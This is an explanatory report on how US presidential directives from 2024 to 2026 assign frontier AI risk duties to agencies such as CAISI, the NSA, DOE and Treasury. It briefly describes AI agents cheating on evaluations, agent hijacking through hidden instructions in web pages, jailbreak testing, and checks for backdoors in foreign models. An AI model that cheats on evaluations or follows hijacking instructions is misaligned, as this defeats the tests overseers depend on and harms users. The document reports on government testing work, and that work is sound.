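# Who handles frontier AI risk in the US executive branch: the 2024 national security memorandum, the 2025 AI Action Plan and the 2026 directives that followed

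## The documents, the agencies and the force each document has

Frontier AI risk usually means the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model might help someone break into computer networks or develop a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or it might do serious harm without anyone directing it. US presidents have divided responsibility for these dangers among departments that already dealt with the underlying threats. Joe Biden set out the division in October 2024 in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). Donald Trump revised it in July 2025 with his AI Action Plan, and again in June 2026 with an executive order and a memorandum, NSPM-11, which he signed three days apart.

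Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. Because this definition is relative, a model stops qualifying when better ones appear, even if its own capabilities haven't changed. The duties in NSM-25 therefore shift to the newest models. Trump's order of June 2026 instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a fixed, classified threshold.

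### From Executive Order 14110 to NSPM-11

The first document is Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of 30 October 2023, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. Section 4.8 called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed as NSM-25 on 24 October 2024. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the memorandum, at nearly 40 pages, as the most comprehensive statement of US national security policy on AI up to that time. A companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, came out the same day and set rules for the agencies' own use of AI.

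Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and that day signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), revoking 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to submit an action plan for American "global AI dominance". He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. The deadline for the plan was 22 July 2025, and the White House published it the next day as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan".

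On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which sets up a voluntary scheme for showing the government models with strong cyber capabilities before their release. On 5 June he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on how military and intelligence agencies buy, use and secure AI. One sentence rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing that guidance. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House justified the change by saying that NSM-25 was outdated and had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

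Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June documents as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which the administration had placed relatively few constraints on AI companies. That interpretation fits the order, which starts from the premise that advanced AI creates new security problems. It fits NSPM-11 less well, because that memorandum opens with the complaint that earlier administrations adopted AI too slowly.

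### NSM-25 under a new president

Biden issued NSM-25 to fulfil part of Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked the order on his first day but left the memorandum off his list of revocations, and it remained in force after Biden left office.

The law on whether directives survive a change of president has been settled since 2000. In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Randolph Moss, then acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised the White House that the heading on a presidential document makes no difference to its force. A directive is as binding as an executive order, and both remain in effect under the next president until he acts, unless the text provides otherwise. Moss cited a 1945 opinion that had treated a letter from Franklin Roosevelt as a directive with the force of law. NSM-25 has no expiry date,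 and Biden used it to ask the main departments for annual reports for "at least the next 5 years".

Whether NSM-25 is still in force depends on whether Trump acted against it, and he had several occasions to do so in early 2025. In Executive Order 14148 he told his national security adviser to review every National Security Memorandum of the Biden years and to recommend within 45 days, by 6 March 2025, which to rescind. On 14 March he signed a second round of revocations, *Executive Order 14236* (2025). It revoked two National Security Memoranda, number 3 on the national security workforce and number 18 on arms transfers, but not number 25. The review he ordered in Executive Order 14179 may have reached NSM-25, but that order gave the power to suspend or rescind to the heads of agencies, for their own agencies' actions, and an agency head cannot rescind a president's memorandum.

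LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote after the November 2024 election that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day, but that national security policy often carries over from one administration to the next. A 2025 episode of the Just Security podcast, *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, listed the memorandum among the Biden policies "still in place". It stayed in place until 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months into Trump's term, and for most of that time the Action Plan was in place too.

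The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did weaken NSM-25. Biden had taken the memorandum's basic definitions from section 3 of the order and based several of its tasks on work that agencies were doing under section 4. For example, the developer guidance he wanted from the Commerce Department was to build on guidelines issued under the order. Some of the memorandum's duties also depend on the term "dual-use foundation model", so after January 2025 officials had to rely on a revoked document for its definition.

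Agencies were to send their NSM-25 reports to the president through the national security adviser, whom Trump had also told to search Biden's memoranda for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values". In the spring of 2025, agencies still had binding instructions from a former president, but the office that should have followed up with them was considering whether to rescind those instructions, so a duty's legal force in this period is weak evidence that anyone carried it out.

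### The agencies

The Commerce Department deals with the AI companies. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards and houses the government's testing office for AI models. Biden made that office the companies' main point of contact for voluntary testing. It was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

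The Department of Energy (DOE) handles nuclear matters and runs the national laboratories. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security. A serious test of what information about weapon design a model can provide involves secrets protected by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is a practical reason to keep such tests in a department that already handles those secrets.

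The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the federal government's civilian networks, can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. DHS also has specialists in chemical and biological threats, and Biden asked them to advise on tests in those fields.

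The Defense Department (DOD), which Trump's 2026 documents call the Department of War, appears mostly as a user of AI and a sponsor of research. Its National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects classified government networks, and the NSA's AI Security Center works on the security of AI systems. The NSA's director is also the "National Manager" for national security systems, which are the government's computers for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command and weapons. Trump set out this role again in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The Committee on National Security Systems, which dates from 1990 according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), sets separate rules for these systems.

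The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 organisations of the intelligence community, including the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. Health and Human Services takes part in the biological work. The Treasury had no task in the risk section of NSM-25 but received a leading role in cyber defence in June 2026.

Several White House offices sit above the agencies. The national security adviser heads the staff of the National Security Council, where departments settle their differences over security policy. The president's science adviser works with the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees spending and writes management rules for agencies, and the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy. Under NSM-25, nearly all reports went through the national security adviser. Trump spread that role among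 more officials in NSPM-11. For example, a joint strategy on AI security goes to the science adviser, the OMB director, the National Cyber Director and the national security adviser for review. The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent of NSM-25's annual reports to the president.

Biden addressed NSM-25 to 26 officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had the lead on testing under that memorandum. NSPM-11, which replaced it, has 15 addressees. It does not mention Commerce in the address list or the body, so the department has no assignment under it, but Trump gave Commerce a consulting role in the June 2026 order.

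### What "shall" commits an agency to

The orders and memoranda are instructions from the president to his subordinates. Their operative verb is "shall", which usually follows the name of an agency and often comes with a deadline. NSM-25 gave the NSA 120 days to develop a capability for classified testing of models' usefulness in cyber attacks, and gave the Energy Department 270 days to send the president its first assessment of nuclear risk. Trump's 2026 documents take the same form. The June order sets deadlines of 30 and 60 days, and NSPM-11 sets deadlines of 90 and 120 days, the last of which fell on 3 October 2026.

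Some uses of "shall" are firmer than others, and an official could satisfy the weaker ones by doing very little. The NSA "shall develop" its capability, while the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" the nuclear equivalent, and the National Science Foundation "shall seek to convene" scientific publishers to agree on standards. Eight agencies "shall, as appropriate" give priority to safety research, which leaves each agency to decide how much is appropriate.

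All the orders and memoranda also share closing clauses. Under these clauses, the documents leave each agency's statutory powers unchanged, apply only as far as Congress has provided the money, and create no right that anyone could enforce in court. No company, citizen or advocacy group can therefore sue an agency for missing a deadline. Congress can question the agency about the delay, but only the president can insist that it act.

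The Action Plan takes a different form. Trump ordered his advisers to write it, but it consists of lists headed "Recommended Policy Actions". In the text held by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), a typical entry names a lead agency and a task. One calls for NIST, at the Commerce Department, to revise its guide to managing AI risk, and another calls for the Office of Science and Technology Policy to ask businesses which regulations hinder them. Some entries name no agency, such as the one on changing federal procurement guidelines so that the government contracts only with developers of "objective" language models. Dates and sums of money are rare. One of the few entries with a schedule calls for CAISI to hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year.

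A recommendation of this kind becomes a duty only when the president orders it or an agency adopts it under its existing powers. The plan was therefore formally weaker than NSM-25, the memorandum it overlapped with. In practice it may well have been stronger, because it set out the wishes of the president in office, who could dismiss the heads of the departments concerned, while NSM-25 set out those of his predecessor.

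None of the four documents gives an agency new power over a private AI developer. All testing in NSM-25 is voluntary, and Biden made the first round "subject to private sector cooperation". The AI Action Plan consists of recommendations to the government itself. In the June 2026 order, Trump added an explicit limit that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NSPM-11 offers security partnerships to "willing" companies. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but this puts no pressure on a developer that sells nothing to the national security agencies.

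### The deadlines of NSM-25

The force of a memorandum depends heavily on who is in office when its tasks fall due. Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the election and 88 days before the inauguration. A few of its administrative deadlines fell before the inauguration. For instance, the Defense Department and ODNI had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and the agencies' chief AI officers had 45 days to form a coordination group.

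Section 3.3 of the 2024 memorandum, "Managing Risks to AI Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness", sets out the duties on frontier AI risk. Its earliest deadline was 120 days after the memorandum was issued.

| Day | Date | Tasks due under section 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | NSA: capability for classified cyber testing. DOE: capability for nuclear and radiological testing |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI: preliminary tests of at least two frontier models, guidance for developers, benchmarks. DOE: first nuclear evaluations. National Science Foundation: talks with publishers on biological and chemical models |
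| 210 | 22 May 2025 | DOE, DHS and AISI: roadmap for classified biological and chemical testing |
| 240 | 21 June 2025 | Several agencies: support for AI tools that improve biosafety and biosecurity |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | AISI and DOE: first yearly reports to the president. DOE: pilot project for classified biological and chemical tests |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | White House offices: guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

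Every dated task in the section came due under Trump, though agencies could start early and had 88 days under Biden to do so. The first yearly reports, which would have given the president the test results and an assessment of the test methods, were due two days before the White House published the Action Plan. The last deadline passed seven weeks before Trump rescinded the memorandum.

### The classified annexes

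Part of the division of duties is secret. NSM-25 had a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The annex evidently assigned tasks to agencies, because Biden required them to cover those tasks in their yearly reports. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026.

The annex's secrecy matters most when a duty seems to disappear. If the public text of NSM-25 assigns a task and the public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent, the administration may have dropped the task or moved it into the annex. A move is plausible for tasks that were always going to involve secret work, such as testing models against classified information on weapons, but less plausible for work that depends on openness, such as publishing guidance for developers.

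## Testing frontier models before release: the Commerce Department

In NSM-25, Biden gave most of the unclassified testing to AISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Its main job was to test models before deployment, while their developers could still add safeguards or delay the release. The office has changed its name twice since then, and observers disagree about whether its purpose changed too.

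### The mandate of October 2024

Section 3.3(c) of the White House memorandum made AISI the companies' main contact for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. It required the Commerce Department to build an "enduring capability" to lead unclassified safety tests on behalf of the whole government. These tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Where appropriate, they were also to cover other risks and harm to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, in areas such as privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and personal safety.

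Biden assigned two subjects to agencies other than AISI. The Energy Department led on nuclear risk, and agencies that wanted to use an AI system for national security had to evaluate it themselves. Any agency could still test a model it was thinking of buying. AISI therefore examined what a model might allow members of the public to do, and had no say in whether the same model was reliable enough for an intelligence analyst to use.

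The first task had a deadline of 22 April 2025. By then AISI was to "pursue" preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, provided the companies cooperated. The tests had to assess whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

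AISI was to share the results, and any fixes worth making before release, with the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies.

AISI also had to issue guidance for developers by the same date on testing for and managing risks. The guidance had to cover how to measure, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyber attack. It also had to explain how to prevent misuse, check that safeguards work, and manage risk from early development through to release. Biden also included "societal risks", such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. Separately, AISI had to develop or recommend benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

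Three further requirements would have gathered the government's knowledge of model risks at AISI. Every agency that conducted or funded safety tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days of completion, subject to the rules on classified information. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. AISI also had to report to the president each year on what the tests had found, whether the models had needed fixes, whether those fixes had worked and whether the test methods were adequate.

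### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no example of a standard that had limited anyone, and AISI's tests had been voluntary from the start. He also argued, more practically, that the department should use its expertise to understand fast-developing AI systems and find vulnerabilities in both American and foreign ones.

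The tasks in the statement are closer to Biden's than its rhetoric suggests. CAISI would still be the industry's main point of contact, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it work that Biden had not given AISI: comparing American and adversary systems, looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models, and representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

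The Action Plan followed seven weeks later. In AGORA's copy, 17 of the recommendations name CAISI, although one appears twice. The most important is for CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that know about cyber risk and CBRNE weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). Another is for CAISI to assess the dangers of using adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The plan also recommends that CAISI study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes.

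The table compares AISI's duties under NSM-25 with the tasks that Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan gave to CAISI.

| AISI under NSM-25 | CAISI under the June 2025 statement and the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Primary contact for developers | The same role |
| Lead voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risk | The same role; the plan adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
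| Test for system autonomy | No counterpart |
| Test, where appropriate, for harm to civil rights, privacy and free expression | No counterpart, except a check of Chinese models for censorship |
| Test at least two models within 180 days | No number and no deadline |
| Guidance for developers on safety, security and societal risks | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; resources for federal agencies' own evaluations |
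| Benchmarks for general capabilities | Build and update national security evaluations; compare American and adversary systems |
| Tell a developer about a dangerous finding | No explicit duty |
| Yearly report to the president | No counterpart |
| Receive other agencies' test results within 30 days | No counterpart; meetings at least twice a year to share evaluation methods |

With the yearly report and the 30-day rule gone, no official has to collect test results from across the government or tell the president whether the testing methods are any good. CAISI can still tell a developer about a dangerous finding without an explicit instruction, because it is already in contact with the company during a test. The meetings in the Action Plan are for sharing good practice in building evaluations, not for sharing their results.

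The removal of civil rights testing looks deliberate, because in the same plan the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. The plan kept free expression as a subject for CAISI's tests, but only for models from China. It also doesn't assign CAISI to test for autonomy, but that omission is different because other parts of the plan express concern about controlling AI systems.

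The plan also made both of Biden's exclusions less clear. CBRNE includes nuclear risk, so on paper CAISI now leads a field that Biden had reserved for the Energy Department, with other agencies as its partners. However, Lutnick's statement gives CAISI only unclassified evaluations, and much of the nuclear work needs classified information. The other exclusion covered the government's own use of AI. The plan has CAISI advise on an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, which falls well short of testing systems for them but is closer to that work than Biden had allowed.

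While NSM-25 remained in force, CAISI formally held AISI's duties, including the yearly report, although the Commerce Secretary had given it a different list of duties. Since June 2026, its mandate has rested on the secretary's list, the Action Plan, and the department's consulting role under the June 2026 order. That order gives the NSA a part in designating covered models.

### Agreements with developers

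AISI already had two testing partners when Biden signed NSM-25. According to the EA Crux Project, an online wiki, AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024 that gave it access to their models. It published its first joint evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute in November 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a second in December, on OpenAI's o1. AISI had therefore tested two models before Trump took office, as many as Biden wanted tested by April 2025.

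CAISI kept the earlier agreements after the change of president, but renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This gave it agreements with five of the leading American developers, up from two under AISI.

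Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. Developers frequently supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, which helps testers measure what a model can do. An ordinary commercial model may refuse to help with a cyber attack that it is capable of carrying out, and someone could still use that ability by stealing the model or getting around its restrictions.

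The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Biden had assigned unclassified testing to Commerce and classified testing to other agencies. The 2026 agreements keep CAISI as the developers' contact but let specialists with classified knowledge take part in the tests.

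By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that their developers had not released. This is far more than the two that Biden asked for as a start, but the numbers aren't strictly comparable because NIST's total seems to include assessments made after release. NIST's announcement doesn't break the total down by date, company or risk. It also doesn't show whether any developer changed or delayed a model because of what CAISI found, which was one of the things Biden wanted in the yearly report.

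CAISI also took on other work in 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes its partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, and an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to NIST's list of CAISI news, CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. Because this is civilian purchasing, it would not have breached Biden's exclusion for national security uses, but it makes CAISI an adviser to government buyers as well as a tester of public risks.

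It is less clear how CAISI's tests fit into the voluntary scheme that Trump set up in June 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House settled the scheme's framework in August but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore can't check which tests it assigns to CAISI or what developers must do with the results.

### Published evaluations of Chinese models

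Most of CAISI's published testing concerns Chinese models. The office first evaluated models from DeepSeek and then applied its method to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The NIST page on Kimi includes results for hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It also includes a "CCP alignment score", which compares how closely answers from Kimi, OpenAI's GPT-5 and other systems follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. The White House had asked for this political test in the Action Plan.

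CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, shows the method in more detail. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI placed the model at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI therefore put the model, the best Chinese one it had assessed, eight months behind the leading American ones.

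CAISI combines the benchmark results into a single score. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, so a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, the previous Chinese leader, which makes its odds about 3.2 times as high. On a task that Kimi K2.5 had a 50% chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 76% chance. Digital Today describes a task as three times more likely to be solved, which is true only of the odds.

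Two design choices make the result more credible. According to NIST, CAISI committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made the Chinese model look weak. It also included tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own technical report. The model was competitive with leading American systems on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but it did worse on several of the others, including a set of abstract puzzles whose questions are not fully public, an unpublished software test and a collection of hacking challenges. This may be because developers, knowingly or not, tune their models to well-known tests, or because DeepSeek reported its best results.

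CAISI also published a favourable finding, that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than other models of similar ability. Before making the comparison, it excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text by which companies bill.

The gap looked smaller by the summer. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model, released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Going by release dates alone, it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

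The UK AI Security Institute's own tests provide a partial check on the cyber result. The institute uses simulated networks in which a model has to work through a long attack step by step. On one of these, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as an older and weaker Anthropic model. The two governments' testers agree that GLM-5.2 was a strong cyber model for its date, but it was further behind American models in the British simulation than in CAISI's figure. The UK institute treats the simulations as weaker evidence than its larger set of short cyber tasks, where the gap was smaller. A model may also stall in a long attack because it plans badly, even if it has the hacking skill to continue.

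CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's defences, with mixed results. According to NIST (2026), the model seemed harder to jailbreak (talk out of its restrictions) than other Chinese open-weight models. It also seemed more resistant to agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document redirect a model that is working for someone else. But CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well they hold up in such tests. Capability results are therefore a better guide to the danger of such models than safeguard results.

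In a preliminary evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, CAISI estimated the model's cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, while the other models' scores came from a larger and more varied set of tasks. NIST acknowledges that this widens the margin of error. The estimate may be useful as an early warning, but it is too imprecise for close comparisons between Chinese and American models.

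### Staff, money and control

CAISI is a small office for the amount of work it has been assigned. Its allocation is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), or about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 it had six technical teams, including ones for cyber, chemistry and biology, and AI agent security, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. Several people have left since then, and OpenAI, whose models the office tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

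The office has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and in November the office still had no permanent director.

During the same period, control of the office began to shift towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, dates the start of the shift to about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage the office jointly with him. In October the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials to the White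 House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described the arrangement as informal.

The second name change came that autumn. In late September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the one Lutnick issued in June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

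### The same work or a new purpose

Lutnick presented the June 2025 change as a break with the past, and some observers agreed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a "sharp ideological divergence" between CAISI and its predecessor. Others expected the work to continue much as before. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed CAISI's focus on security and model risks as a sign that the administration believed innovation and security go "hand in hand". Its president, Brad Carson, was more worried about whether the office would have enough money and authority.

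Both judgements date from the announcement and were based only on the statement itself. The record since then supports the continuity view on the central question of whether the government still tests American models for dangerous abilities before their release. CAISI kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, added three more companies and completed dozens of evaluations. It also obtained models with reduced safeguards and opened the tests to specialists from other agencies. Lutnick would have had little need for new agreements if he had meant to end safety testing in all but name. Axios made a similar point in May 2026, noting that CAISI had carried on testing although people had expected it to turn from safety towards faster AI development.

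There is a stronger case that the purpose of the testing has changed. Biden wanted the results to reach the developer, the president and, through guidance, the rest of the industry. Under Lutnick, CAISI took on a role in economic competition, and its published model evaluations have dealt largely with how far behind Chinese developers are. It was also given the job of opposing foreign regulation. That job is in tension with neutral measurement, because finding serious risks in American models gives arguments to foreign governments that want to regulate them.

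Confidentiality is a more innocent explanation for the focus on China, and it surely accounts for part of it, but it can't account for all of it. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish whatever it finds, whereas an American company that hands over an unreleased model without its safeguards will expect discretion. Yet AISI and its British counterpart published their results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, even though AISI also had access to Anthropic's models through a voluntary agreement.

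By August 2026 even the public reports had stopped, and members of Congress were asking why. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials close to the president could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the White House could bring the office more influence and perhaps more money. The timing doesn't show which of them is right. If The Information's account is correct, the two White House officials were already helping to manage CAISI when it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so their involvement did not by itself prevent publication. CAISI also lost a director that month, which may have contributed as much to the halt.

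Whatever the cause, the lack of published results is a more serious change than either new name. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up internal evaluations or hire outside evaluators. The advantage of a government tester is that the companies it examines don't pay it and can't dismiss it, although they can refuse it access under a voluntary scheme. That advantage is worth much less to the public if nobody outside the government can read the results.

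The methods need outside scrutiny too. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. Older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. CAISI's own researchers have written about agents that cheat on evaluations. In NSM-25, Biden required a yearly judgement on whether the government's methods were adequate, but neither Lutnick nor the Action Plan asked CAISI for one.

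## Cyber capabilities: the NSA, CISA and the Treasury

The division of duties has changed more for cyber than for any other risk since 2024. Biden split the testing between AISI and the NSA, according to whether it needed classified information. In the 2025 Action Plan, the Trump White House put the Commerce Department's testing office in the lead. In June 2026, Trump gave the most important decision to the director of the NSA and put the Treasury in charge of coordinating repairs to software flaws, including those that AI systems find.

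### From NSM-25 to the Action Plan

The published text of NSM-25 gave the NSA's AI Security Center until 21 February 2025 to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of AI models. The tests had to assess how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The NSA's intelligence work made it a natural choice. Classified tests can also use unpublished attack methods, so a model can't do well just by repeating its training data.

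AISI remained responsible for unclassified cyber tests and for dealing with developers. The NSA had to coordinate with AISI and, like other agencies, share its results. In the memorandum's section on frontier risks, Biden required yearly testing reports from AISI and the Energy Department but not from the NSA, whose findings would reach him through AISI's report.

CISA's job was to keep applying AISI's guidance to critical infrastructure, with no tests to run. Two earlier directives required it to apply that guidance. Trump later revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, but the other, a 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure security, did not depend on that order.

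The Action Plan entry that put CAISI in the lead did not name the NSA. The NSA still had its duty under NSM-25, but the new president's plan gave it no explicit role in testing models for cyber risk.

### Mythos and the change of policy

The administration's approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Someone with such a model could repair the flaws or use them to break into systems. Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software first.

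OpenAI was making similar choices about its cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the company was trying that month to sign up US agencies, state governments and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

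Private companies were therefore deciding which governments, banks and software makers would get early access. NSM-25's voluntary tests let officials learn what a model could do, but the developer still chose who received it and when. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 covers both testing and early access.

The White House revised and postponed the order before Trump signed it. An early, unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed an order nearly identical to the final one after inviting AI executives to the signing. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes between the May draft and the signed text. The period of government access fell from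 90 days to 30 (some industry officials had wanted 14), and the Commerce Secretary joined the list of people to consult. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

### Who designs, who decides and who advises

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives different groups of officials control over different steps.

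| Task | Who carries it out | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified benchmarking process and design the voluntary framework | Treasury; Defense Department through the NSA; DHS through CISA | White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce through NIST |
| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA director; other Defense Department officials as appropriate |
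| Work out whether a particular model is covered | The developer with "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |
| Choose trusted partners for early access | The developer with "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |
| Run the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director; NSA; CISA |

Commerce has input into how the government builds the tests and the framework, and the Treasury helps design the process that produces the threshold, but neither has a listed role in setting the threshold itself. The NSA director must consult other officials on the threshold but doesn't need their agreement.

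The wording leaves some doubt about how far the director's power extends. The order instructs the agencies to determine the threshold for a covered model and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, that phrase covers only the threshold. Lawyers have generally taken it to include deciding whether each model qualifies, which is more practical because the director would be applying a secret standard that the NSA had set. However, Trump names no agency where he describes developers asking whether their models qualify.

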